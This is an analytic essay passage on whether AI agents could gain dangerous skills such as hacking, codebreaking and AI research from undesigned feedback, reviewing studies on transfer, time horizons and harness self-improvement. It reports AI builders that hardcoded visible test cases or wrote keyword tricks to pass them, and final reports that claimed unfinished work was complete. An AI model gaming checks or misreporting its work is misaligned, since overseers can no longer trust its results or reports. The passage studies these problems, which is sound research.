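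## Where could feedback come from if nobody designed it?

A model left alone with its own judgement may learn to satisfy a faulty judge, but few learners are that isolated. Programs crash, customers complain, and archives record how millions of decisions turned out. Nobody arranged any of this to teach an AI, yet an AI could learn from it. Kaj Sotala, a researcher on the long-term risks of AI, made this case in detail in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*

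### Other people's games

Sotala accepts that expertise needs feedback, and that people who practise without it may just repeat their mistakes. But he argues that the feedback doesn't have to come from interacting with the world. For example, chess players spend more time studying grandmasters' published games than playing opponents. At each position, the student predicts the grandmaster's next move and then looks it up. If the prediction was different, the student goes back to see what they missed.

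People find this tiring and can study only one game at a time. Sotala argues that an AI with enough computing power could do the same with everything it observes, and study many records at once. To learn social skills, it could predict people's behavior in online videos, mailing lists and forums, then check what they actually did. It would be limited mainly by the time needed to find, download and process the material. He thinks an AI could also master software security and mathematics largely without interaction. Physics would probably require new experiments, but an AI might become powerful enough from the easier fields alone. He concludes that the need for interaction would not necessarily slow its learning much, and that an AI might become a dominant actor within days or weeks.

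Sotala was answering the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, among others. In *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Hibbard argues that intelligence depends on knowledge as well as computing power, and that gaining knowledge requires interaction with the world. He therefore thinks a sudden leap in AI is unlikely. He adds that these interactions would make an AI project hard to keep secret. But Hibbard doesn't explain why records couldn't replace interaction, which is the step Sotala disputes.

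Sotala concedes that an AI's simulation of people is only as good as its existing model of them, whereas it can simulate chess perfectly because it has the complete rules. To find out where its model of people is wrong, the AI needs outside data, which Sotala expects it to get from recorded conversations.

Language models have since borne out much of this argument. Their first phase of training, predicting the next word, is the grandmaster exercise on an enormous scale. Records also provide far more feedback than trial and error does. According to *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a model in the first phase gets a token's worth of information (a token is a word or part of one) for every token it produces. In reinforcement learning, which works by trial and error, it may produce thousands or even millions of tokens before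 it gets a single bit.

If a model gives the actual next token a probability of one in eight, seeing that token provides log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information. A pass-or-fail result provides at most one bit, and an average of 0.08 bits if the model passes 1% of the time.

### What the records leave out

More bits of information don't always produce more skill. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) points out that people get better at a job by picking out the few lessons that matter, not by memorising a transcript of every working day. When a model is trained to predict the whole transcript, most of the training goes into details that don't help it do the job well.

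Archives are also incomplete. Scientists publish successful experiments more readily than failed ones, so a model may learn which method people used but not which others they tried first. Some skills are never written down, and others are written down late, as the nurses' signs of infection in newborns were.

Other knowledge is too local for anyone to publish. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel recalls a biologist who had been deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that training a model to do this would be easy. Patel objects that each laboratory prepares its slides differently, so someone would have to build another training process for the next laboratory, and another for the next small task.

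The most serious omission from records is the effect of the learner's own actions. The record of a grandmaster's game doesn't show what would have followed if a chess student had played a different move, but the student can use the rules to analyse the position. Someone reading a transcript of a negotiation has no such rules for working out how the other side would have answered a different offer.

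A model can predict accurately and still choose the wrong action. Suppose a hospital's records cover 100 severe cases and 100 mild ones but don't include severity. Doctors gave a drug to 80 of the severe patients and 20 of the mild ones. It cut the death rate from 40% to 30% in severe cases and from 10% to 5% in mild ones. Yet 25% of the treated patients died, compared with 16% of the untreated, because doctors mostly treated the sickest. A model trained on these records would correctly predict more deaths among treated patients. If it inferred that the drug was harmful, it would withhold a drug that saves lives, and a million more records like these would only make it more confident. A trial that assigned the drug at random would show that the drug reduces deaths.

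Imitation can also leave a learner in situations that the records barely cover. If the learner departs from an expert's course at 1% of steps, it has only a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without a departure (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). After the first departure, it may be in a situation that the expert would have avoided.

Archives can still help an AI learn to act, because they include randomised trials, bug reports with the eventual fix, and accounts of how people recovered from mistakes. But they can show the effects only of actions that somebody took and wrote down.

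### When a better learner finds the pattern

Sotala also argues that whether a field is regular depends partly on who is studying it. Weather forecasting relied mostly on guesswork until modern meteorology found cues that predict the weather. An AI might find similar cues for predicting human behaviour. Sotala cites research in which fairly simple statistical methods, using only people's Facebook "likes", produced slightly more accurate personality profiles than their friends did.

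This is a good reply to anyone who takes human failure as proof that a task is impossible. But meteorologists had instruments to help them find those cues, and they could compare each forecast with the weather that followed. Sotala himself notes that small errors in the initial measurements grow, so having too few observations will always limit long-range forecasts. If errors double every two days, halving the initial error extends a forecast by two days, and reducing the error a thousandfold extends the forecast by only about twenty.

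His example from economics also shows how long a correction can take. A professor predicted that unemployment in Poland would rise from under 1% to perhaps 10% as the country moved to a market economy. It rose more slowly, probably because the government closed fewer unproductive plants than it had said it would. The professor could have added the government's caution to the model, but only after watching the policy unfold.

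### Why checking is not enough

An agent that acts for itself can get results that no archive contains. Results come fastest in software, but even there the quick ones are incomplete. *Position* (2026), a paper on how to judge AI programmers, ranks the slowest signals as closest to the truth. These take days or weeks to arrive and include whether a project accepts a change or later reverses it, and what customers report.

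Markets give exact numerical feedback, but luck can hide whether a decision was good. People's responses can teach a model a lot if there are enough of them. According to Patel, the code editor Cursor has a model that learns from whether users accept its suggested edits, and it handles more than 400 million requests a day. However, all those users are teaching it the same narrow skill. One person's working session provides too little data to train a model on what is specific to that person's job.

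Patel argues that a task has to be "grindable" as well as checkable. By "grindable" he means that many copies of a model can attempt it in parallel, from the same starting point, in a simulator that always responds the same way to the same action. A developer can give a thousand agents identical copies of a software project and ask each to add the same feature. If some succeed and others fail, the difference must come from what they did, so training can reinforce what worked.

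Patel thinks this helps explain why AI had been slower to learn to use websites than to program. Checking whether an online order went through is easy, but Amazon would block a thousand bots practising on its checkout page. Developers can build copies of popular websites for AI to practise on, but this is expensive. Patel names other possible causes, including a shortage of good visual training data, so the comparison is suggestive at best. He also expects progress to speed up once AI can build the copies itself.

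No such copy exists for starting a business, winning court cases or helping a candidate win an election. The result may take months or years, and nobody can rerun an election with one speech changed. Suppose a lawyer wins half of a certain type of case, and a new opening argument would raise this to 55%. Detecting that improvement reliably would take about 1,600 cases with each argument. If each trial were a one-second software test, running all 3,200 one after another would take less than an hour.

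People become good at law and politics after far fewer attempts than AI models need. Patel attributes this to how little models learn from each training example, which he estimates is about a millionth of what a person learns. His argument is therefore about current training methods, and a system that learned more from each attempt would need fewer of them.

Models already learn quickly from the context of a session, and Patel describes a way to move those lessons into the weights. After a long session, training pushes the original model to match the predictions of a copy that has the whole session in its context. This method, called on-policy self-distillation, needs no final score. But if the copy drew a wrong conclusion from the session, the original will learn it too.

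### Practice worlds that an AI builds

If an AI can't reset the world, it could build a simulation that it can reset. Patel calls this "dreaming" and admits that it is speculative. His example is EfficientZero, a program that learns Atari video games. For each step in the real game, it plays dozens of simulated games, and after two hours of real play it would probably beat a person given the same time to learn. Its simulator is useful because real play keeps correcting it. Sotala's concession applies to any simulator of people or institutions, since practising for longer inside it can't reveal how it differs from the real people or institutions.

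Researchers have had more success adapting simulators that people built. *EnvHarness* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had one AI agent, the designer, change the practice tasks of another, the learner. The designer watches the learner try a task, diagnoses its weaknesses and changes the conditions. Suppose the task is to put a clean mug on a desk in a text-based game. The designer can hide the mug in a drawer, shorten the room's description or, if the task is too hard, clean the mug in advance. The learner then tries again, and the designer rejects or revises any version that is unsolvable or too easy.

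The same model played both parts, so the learner was not copying a stronger one. The learner wrote lessons from its experience, and the researchers tested it on tasks it had not practised. On an unfamiliar kind of household task, lessons from the redesigned practice raised its success rate to 70.4%, compared with 61.4% for lessons from the original tasks. On a benchmark of real software bugs, 300 redesigned tasks raised its success rate from 47.7% to 54.8%, compared with 52.1% for the same number of original tasks and 50.4% for tasks from an automatic generator.

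An AI can evidently design useful practice for itself. But people wrote the check for whether the clean mug reached the desk, and the AI designing the practice couldn't change it. Huang and colleagues deliberately kept these human-written checks. They note that when AI writes both the environment and the checker, developers have to generate far more than they need and filter it heavily, and some errors still get through. Their method also assumes that the simulator can return to exactly the same starting state, and Patel finds that most of the world can't be reset this way.

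### Agents that rewrite their own scaffolding

An agent can also improve the program around the model, known as its scaffolding or harness, which supplies its instructions, tools and memory. *Recursive Self-Improvement*, a 2026 essay, describes an agent that spent 17 hours and about $50 of computing revising the harness around a model called Kimi K3. The model's weights stayed the same, but it completed 79 of 89 command-line tasks, up from 69. The new harness handled retries better and detected when the model was stuck in a loop.

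The agent did not decide what counted as completing a task. According to the essay, agents throughout this research likewise edit their prompts, tools and code but do not control the final score. In *Self-Harness* (2026), for instance, the scores come from the benchmarks' own tests. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026) also hides the final test from the agent making the revisions. A survey, *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), describes current systems as "bounded, verifiable loops" that work within objectives set by people. No public system yet makes its own checker stricter without gaining a way to cheat it, according to the essay.

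An agent could sometimes improve its own harness without a developer's help by using public benchmarks and software tests. But it could do so only for skills that somebody had already worked out how to score, and the improvement might not extend beyond the test.

Researchers disagree about whether such gains carry over to new tasks. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) let agents revise their harnesses using 45 command-line tasks, chose the best version on another 10, and tested it on 34 new ones. The four reported results changed by between −1.4 and +1.2 percentage points, although the same method had produced clear gains on tasks the agents had practised. With only 34 test tasks, the experiment could have missed a gain of a few points. *Raven* (2026), by contrast, reports that revised harnesses did better on new tasks from all seven benchmarks tried.

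New tasks from the same benchmark may not settle the matter, because they share its quirks. Memorised answers won't help an agent with new questions, but if the whole benchmark has an accidental pattern, the agent can add a rule to the harness that exploits the pattern, and the rule will keep working on questions the agent has never seen. *Bad Genius* (2026) examines this problem in a benchmark of office questions and proposes changing how the test works as well as its questions. As a related precaution, *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) revises one harness on five benchmarks at once and tests it on five others.

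### High scores on the tests an agent can see

*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) measured how badly visible tests can mislead. The researchers asked AI models to build new agents, extend existing ones or improve an existing agent's score. For the first two kinds of task, the model received written requirements and two example cases, and it could submit its work repeatedly to see how it scored on the examples. The researchers then froze the agent and ran it on six hidden cases, which covered some requirements that the instructions stated but the examples didn't test.

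| | Visible cases | Hidden cases |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven new agents that did well in development | 90 or more out of 100 | 9.9 on average |
| One extension of an existing agent | 100 | 28.3 |
| Average gain from improving existing agents | +13.1 | +1.8 |
| Gain from one model's changes to an office-work agent | +59.4 | −15.1 |

In the last of these, the builder had looked for keywords that identified the visible task types and written special instructions for each. One of the eleven new agents had its two example cases written directly into the code.

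Gaming explains only part of the gap, because much of the software didn't work. Of 270 hidden runs of the new agents that the researchers traced, 58% failed basic checks, nearly always because the agent crashed or ran out of time. Some builders also failed to use good feedback. In eight of ten projects by one model, the feedback identified a broken requirement, but the finished agent still broke it on the hidden cases. Some builders also stopped too soon. Six of 42 final reports on new agents stated that the builder had completed something when its own records showed otherwise, and a builder that thinks it has finished won't use any extra time.

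The visible cases still helped. Agents for translating scientific PDFs scored zero with no visible cases and averaged 34.3 with two. Going from two to four brought no further gain, and for an agent that made slide presentations, the average fell from 33.5 to 15.2. Each figure is the average of only three attempts, so the fall could be chance.

Wang and colleagues also tried asking the builder to write extra test cases and run its agent from start to finish before submitting it. The average score for PDF translation rose from 39.2 to 48.9, which was within the normal variation between attempts, and the score for slides rose only from 29.6 to 31.2. Stronger models have appeared since and may write better tests. But the builders already had every requirement in writing, whereas an agent teaching itself an unfamiliar skill would first have to work out what the requirements were.

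## Do skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to the rest?

An AI may never need to practise a dangerous skill if it picks the skill up while training on something else. Weak checkers and slow results mainly limit systems that practise the skill directly, so an AI could avoid both problems if what it learns from mathematics and programming carries over.

Even weak transfer could greatly improve skills that can't be checked. Suppose the length of programming task a model can handle doubles every four months, and each doubling brings half a doubling in some uncheckable skill. That skill would double every eight months and grow eightfold in two years, without anyone training it. But if transfer stopped at some level, the skill would stay there however much the model practised checkable tasks.

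People's skills often carry over only to very similar tasks. In 1901 Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth had volunteers practise estimating the areas of rectangles, and found that they improved much less at estimating the areas of other shapes. A language model's skills might carry over more widely, because it uses the same weights for every subject and has already been trained on text about most of them.

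### Abilities that arise as by-products

In *To Code, or Not To Code?* (2024), Viraat Aryabumi and colleagues at the AI company Cohere tested one kind of transfer by training similar models with and without computer code in the first phase. Adding code raised scores for reasoning in ordinary language by up to 8.2% and for general knowledge by up to 4.2%. The gains are modest, but code probably caused them, because the researchers controlled what went into the training.

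The best comparison for reinforcement learning is Maggie Huan and colleagues' *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025). Most of the roughly 20 models they examined had become better at mathematics without gaining much elsewhere. They then trained one model on mathematics alone, using two methods. Reinforcement learning also improved its performance on other subjects, whereas teaching it to imitate worked solutions often made it worse at them. So transfer depends on the training method as well as the subject. However, the other subjects also had answer keys, so the experiment didn't test transfer to work that is hard to check.

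The best-known dangerous ability to appear this way is the hacking skill of Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026. Anthropic said it had not explicitly trained the model to hack, and that the skill had emerged from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. Anthropic's 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* reports that the model found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities within weeks.

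If Anthropic's account is right, a developer can create a dangerous ability without intending to. But the skill didn't have to transfer very far. Finding a security flaw involves reading code, working out how it could fail and running it to see, and programmers fix ordinary bugs the same way. Outsiders also don't know how many security problems Anthropic's general coding exercises contained. And hacking attempts can be checked quickly and clearly, so this case is weak evidence about skills that can't be.

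### METR's longer and more open-ended tasks

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it pays experts to attempt most of the tasks, runs each model six times on every task, and fits a curve of roughly this form:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

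Here *p* is the model's chance of success, *t* is the time an expert needs, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon *h* is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. If β is 1, a model with a horizon of 40 hours should succeed at 80% of ten-hour tasks. The 40 hours are human working time, and the model usually finishes several times faster.

METR's original tasks came from programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and software could score them. They eventually became too easy. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes the set as nearly saturated, and by May METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

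In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer. Progress on the longer tasks continued at about the old pace. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of tasks AI could finish was doubling every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year.

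The models did much worse at tasks that depend on judgement. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI systems, then had its own researchers score the designs. The researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

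Yet even here the models had improved. METR rated recent ones such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. That rating is hard to reconcile with the verdict that no design was useful, unless a design could meet METR's bar without being good enough to use. Either way, tasks with so few successes can't show how fast models are improving. Matt Putz, a METR researcher, expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

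METR had seen signs of this gap before. Agents did worse on its messier tasks, and they scored substantially lower when people judged their work as a whole than when automatic tests did. But when METR measured time horizons in other fields, it found similar exponential trends at different levels. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. So a model could be improving at the same rate in two fields and still have a time horizon a hundred times longer in one of them.

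### Trying the models on real work

The research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that no model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, though two of Anthropic's Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by humans, which suggests they would be unreliable graders of their own practice.

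OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% against the employee standard, 17 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The two models are roughly level on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, so the benchmarks mostly didn't measure what made Claude Fable 5.2 better at Epoch's work. This is evidence against the idea that a single general ability improves every skill together, though one organisation's tasks are a small sample.

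Failing every task can also make a model look further from competence than it is. Suppose a report meets the standard only if ten separate things are right, and a model gets each one right 82% of the time. If its errors are independent, only 14% of its reports will pass. At 95%, 60% would pass. Steady progress can therefore go unnoticed for years under a strict standard and then look sudden.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's models did less well on tasks its employees had assigned than on METR's original tasks. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). Coding has some of the best automatic checkers, so a shortage of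 them can't explain all the failures in real work.

The writer Ramez Naam thinks these figures discredit the best-known forecasts. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares the figures with extensions of METR's chart at an 80% success rate. The extended chart gives a horizon of 26.7 hours for 1 September 2026. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's estimate from real work and 177 times Google's, which implies horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. When he matches the models more closely, the ratios fall to 33 and 41.

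Naam considers the objection that some real tasks are impossible. In the formula above, with β at 1, the horizon for 80% success is a quarter of *h*. If 15% of the tasks are impossible, a model has to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, and its horizon falls to a sixteenth of *h*, so the same model would appear four times weaker. Naam is probably right that real work is harder than the benchmarks, but his ratios also include effects of this kind.

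### Does judgement follow a lower curve?

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who writes about AI progress, thinks that abilities which are hard to check lag behind the ones on the well-known charts. One reason to expect this is that reinforcement learning, which developers use to train models, needs a score for every attempt, so it has helped most in mathematics and programming. It is harder to apply to tasks like choosing a research direction, where success is ill-defined and may take years to confirm.

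Benchmark trends give Ord some support. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared four measures of AI progress and found strong evidence that progress had sped up on three of them. The data fit best with separate trends for ordinary models and "reasoning" models, which write out their thinking and have usually had more reinforcement learning. The reasoning models improved two to three times as fast. But all three measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, and Epoch warns that progress on harder-to-check tasks may not have sped up in the same way.

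The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration, even though it also tests programming. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch suggests developers had not focused their training on such conditions. If so, some of the recent gains didn't transfer even to a different style of programming test. But Epoch had only about a year of data from before the reasoning models, so it could have missed an acceleration.

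Anthropic draws the opposite conclusion. It argues that every capability it can measure has followed the same curve, including "squishier" ones such as code quality and success on open-ended tasks, and that the curve has not yet flattened. Claude's success rate on the company's most open-ended coding tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. In one of these tasks, an upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tested one setting after another, found the cause and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic says this work would normally take two to three days.

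This task was open-ended but not hard to check, because anyone could see whether the jobs still crashed. Another copy of Claude judged which sessions had succeeded by looking for a clear success that needed no corrections from the user, so it may have missed mistakes that the user didn't notice.

A second experiment comes closer to testing judgement. Anthropic collected 129 moments when one of its researchers, working with Claude, had taken a wrong turn. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, compared each model's suggestion with what the researcher had done. The best model in November 2025 won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

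The result suggests that newer models choose better next steps than older ones. As Anthropic points out, it doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than the company's researchers, because the test used moments chosen because people had gone wrong. With only 129 cases, the 13-point gain is about twice its standard error, if the two sets of results are treated as independent. The judge also knew how each case turned out, which makes a judgement call easier to check. Nobody could supply that hindsight in time for a decision that takes ten years to play out.

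Anthropic acknowledges large gaps in Claude's judgement about which goals to choose, and says that more data and computing power might never close them. But it thinks AI systems may learn "research taste" the way they learned to explain jokes and solve linguistic riddles, after failing at both for a time.

Ord and Anthropic could both be partly right, because a lower curve can rise just as steeply. Suppose a model's horizon for judgement tasks is a tenth of its horizon for checkable ones, and both double every 3.6 months. The judgement horizon will then stay about a year behind. If it doubles only half as often, the gap will grow from tenfold to more than thirtyfold in a year, but the judgement horizon will still more than triple. The time argument fails only if the judgement horizon levels off. "Every capability we can measure" is weak evidence about that, because the disputed abilities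 are the hardest to measure.

### Rewards from rubrics and model judges

Developers need not wait for transfer if they can train judgement directly. One way is to write a rubric, a list of things a good answer should contain, and have a model judge whether each is present. If *mᵢ* is 1 when an answer meets criterion *i* and 0 when it doesn't, and *wᵢ* is the weight of that criterion, the simplest reward is

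R = Σ wᵢ·mᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Paper Instruments' *Ultramarine 1 Flash* (2026) describes a commercial attempt to do this for finance, law, consulting and operations. The company started from an open model, GLM-5.3 Flash, and trained it on artificial tasks, each with its own rubric. Its average score on six benchmarks of professional work rose by 4.1 points. On the company's own tests, the new model came within three points of Claude Opus 5.5 and cost $0.13 per task, compared with $6.96 for Opus.

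Most of the difficulty was in writing criteria. In one task, a board could approve a financial forecast immediately, but lawyers still had to clear any statement to outsiders. A criterion requiring the phrase "sole forecast basis" would fail good answers that used other words, and one requiring "a useful forecast update" would pass an answer that never mentioned the lawyers. The company solved this by writing a criterion that spelled out what the board could approve and what had to wait, and accepting any wording that distinguished the two.

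Paper Instruments considered learning from real users' requests, but found that users leave too much unsaid. For example, someone who asks about the top ten medical technology companies may mean by revenue, and a rubric built from that person's reaction would penalise an equally sensible answer that ranked them by market value. The company instead generated its tasks and rubrics artificially, with a separate process for each field.

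A gain of 4.1 points shows that models can learn from rewards on work that no program can check exactly. But the product's seller reported this gain, and none of the tests shows whether clients made better decisions. In J-Zero, the judge learned alongside the model it graded, and the model also improved at open-ended tasks such as creative writing, though over only ten rounds.

Somebody also had to realise that the lawyers' approval mattered. A model can write rubrics for professions that people have described at length, because it has read those descriptions. For an unfamiliar skill, its rubrics may repeat the model's misunderstandings, as an agent's tests can. Rubrics can also reward a persuasive plan that would fail in practice.

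### Weak transfer, a closing lag or poor measurement

The gap between checkable tasks and judgement has three possible explanations, which lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | What should happen if it is right | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Weak transfer | More training on mathematics and code leaves judgement almost unchanged | WeirdML V2 did not speed up; models level on Epoch's index were 17 points apart on its work |
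| A lag that closes | Judgement improves at a similar pace, some months or years behind | METR's ratings for designing evaluations rose within a year; other fields show similar trends |
| Poor measurement | The gap shrinks once models and people do the same tasks with the same information | Some real tasks may be impossible, and employees know things the models aren't told |

Poor measurement explains some of it. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that plausible errors in the human completion times could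 move a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. However, METR may have given harder tasks to stronger experts, and the public data aren't enough to determine whether that distorted the trend.

Errors of this size are too small to account for Naam's ratios of 33 and 41. Even multiplied together, the factor of 2.3 and the fourfold effect of impossible tasks would explain only about a ninefold gap. Measurement errors can also favour the models, as when METR's automatic tests passed work that people rated less highly.

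An experiment could separate weak transfer from the other two. A developer would give several copies of one model different amounts of reinforcement learning on mathematics and code alone. Experts would then grade the copies' judgement without knowing which copy they were grading, and would also grade work by people who had the same instructions and information. If the experts often disagreed with one another or rejected the human work too, the measure would be at fault. If they agreed and accepted the human work, but the copies with more training did no better, transfer would be weak.

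Tracking the gap over time is easier but less informative. Developers have begun to train models directly on judgement tasks, so newer models could close the gap because people wrote better rubrics. That wouldn't show that an AI could have made the same progress without such designed feedback. To tell why the gap had closed, outsiders would need to know what each model was trained on, which the leading companies mostly keep secret.

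## Could an agent teach itself hacking, codebreaking or AI research?

An agent doesn't need transfer for a skill it can practise directly. Hacking, codebreaking and much AI research give results that a computer can observe, so they should be among the easiest dangerous capabilities for an agent to teach itself. But even within a single field, feedback varies in speed, accuracy, repeatability and the resources it takes to get.

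| Activity | When results arrive | Cost of a trial | Retries | Reliability of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking a practice network | Seconds to hours | Low | Unlimited | High, for that network |
| Hacking a defended live system | Sometimes never | Low until someone notices | Limited | Low, because failures often go unexplained |
| Running an attack on a cipher | Minutes to hours, if the attack is practical | Low | Unlimited | High |
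| Proving that an impractical attack would work | Weeks, unless software can check the proof | Expert time | Unlimited | High once checked |
| Raising an AI model's test score | Hours to weeks | Often high | Limited by computing power | Moderate, because of chance and gaming |
| Choosing which AI research to do | Months or years | Very high | Few | Low |

### Hacking on practice networks

The UK's AI Security Institute tested the hacking ability of seven AI models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on two simulated networks called cyber ranges. One imitates a company's network and takes 32 steps to complete, and the other imitates an industrial control system and takes 7. With a budget of 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps on the company network, and Anthropic's much newer Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. The best single run on that network completed 22 steps.

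Raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million also improved results by up to 59%, and AISI saw no plateau. In a related analysis, it found that each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same amount, though it had too few runs to estimate the rates precisely.

This kind of growth never stops, but each step takes more tokens than the last. Suppose a model completes 10 steps with 10 million tokens and 16 with 100 million. If it gains 6 steps for every tenfold increase, it will need a billion tokens to complete 22 steps and about 46 billion to complete all 32. Bostrom's mind running at 10,000 times human speed could use that many, since 46 billion is less than 10,000 times 10 million. So the time argument holds up fairly well on practice networks.

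A better model can succeed without such a budget. AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the company network in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial one, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. AISI had already tested an earlier version of the model, and it warns that such updates can change its estimates even when no new model comes out.

The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports AISI's finding that extra computing power helps most where agents can check their own work, for instance by running code, and does very little where feedback is missing or delayed. On HealthBench, a set of medical tasks, every model's performance levelled off within the standard computing budget. This is close to a direct test of whether time can replace feedback, and it suggests that it can't. But medical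 tasks also differ from hacking in other ways, and some of the models may have lacked the necessary knowledge.

AISI also compared the tokens an agent uses with the time a human expert needs, across 289 software and hacking tasks. An agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes the expert a minute, millions on a one-hour task and billions on a one-week task. By these round figures, doubling the length of a task multiplies the tokens by three to four.

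A test with a tight token budget will therefore miss what a model can do on long tasks. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking task models could complete 80% of the time had been doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The estimate used a limit of 2.5 million tokens. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then far exceeded this trend, and AISI could not tell whether they were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

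These tests show what a model can do with more time, which is not quite the same as teaching itself. Working through a billion tokens on one network doesn't change the agent's weights. To get better at hacking in general, it would have to train a successor. Hacking suits that kind of training unusually well because a simulated network can be reset thousands of times and each attempt has a clear result. People built AISI's ranges, however, and an agent that built its own would be practising on its own idea of what a company's network looks like.

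### Defended systems

A live system gives an agent much less information. A failed attempt could mean that the weakness isn't there, that a defence blocked the attempt or that the agent made a mistake, and the agent may have no way to find out which. Some defenders also set up decoys, so the agent can learn the wrong lesson even from an apparent success.

Retries may run out as well. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and each failure has a probability *q* of alerting defenders who then shut the agent out for good. The agent's chance of ever getting in is

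p / (p + (1 − p)·q)

If *p* is 5% and *q* is 10%, the chance of ever succeeding is about 34%, and more time doesn't raise it. On a practice network, where *q* is zero, a hundred independent attempts with the same *p* would have a more than 99% chance of producing at least one success.

This limit protects a particular system better than it protects systems in general. If the outcomes are independent, an attacker who needs to succeed against only one of ten such systems has about a 98% chance. An agent can also study much of the software on live systems without alerting a defender, because that software is available to anyone. But it can't learn in advance how a particular organisation has arranged its network or how the staff will respond. Results from practice networks are therefore better evidence about poorly defended targets than about well-defended ones.

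### Codebreaking

An agent can test an attack on a cipher without a real victim. It can choose a secret key, run the attack and check whether the attack recovers the key. This check is much more reliable than tests the agent writes for its own software, because the recovered key must match the chosen one exactly.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview, working under these conditions, found an attack that halved the effective key size of HAWK, a candidate for a new US standard for digital signatures. Digital signatures prove who sent a message, and HAWK was designed to withstand quantum computers. Experts had reviewed it for two years. Finding the attack took Mythos Preview about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected work of recovering a key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor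 of about 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to attack, and nobody had put HAWK into use.

The one researcher who worked with the model had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this branch of cryptography, and mostly gave advice on project management, such as how to keep track of ideas. *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), from Leiden University, where some of HAWK's designers work, confirms the weakness. The designers withdrew HAWK the day after Anthropic published the attack, according to PostQuantum.com.

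Extra attempts clearly helped. Several copies of the model worked in parallel, and after one dismissed the crucial idea as infeasible, another found a way to make it work. A single copy might have given up on the idea. But the agents could also run the finished attack in full, which convinced both them and the researcher that it worked.

Anthropic's second result didn't have that check. Mythos Preview made the best known attack on a weakened form of AES 200 to 800 times faster. AES is the most widely used cipher of its kind, and the weakened form, which researchers study, has 7 rounds of scrambling instead of 10. Nobody could run the attack, because it requires encrypting about 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages. The model took a week to find it, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was right. They weren't cryptographers, and spent several hundred hours learning enough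 to follow the argument. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), on the blog Cryptography Engineering, describes the HAWK and AES results as very different in quality.

So the model could find something new even where it could not try out the final attack, though it did test parts of the idea by computer. Without a full run, people needed far longer to check the result than the model had needed to produce it. Anthropic's researchers report that they spent most of their time over several months on verification.

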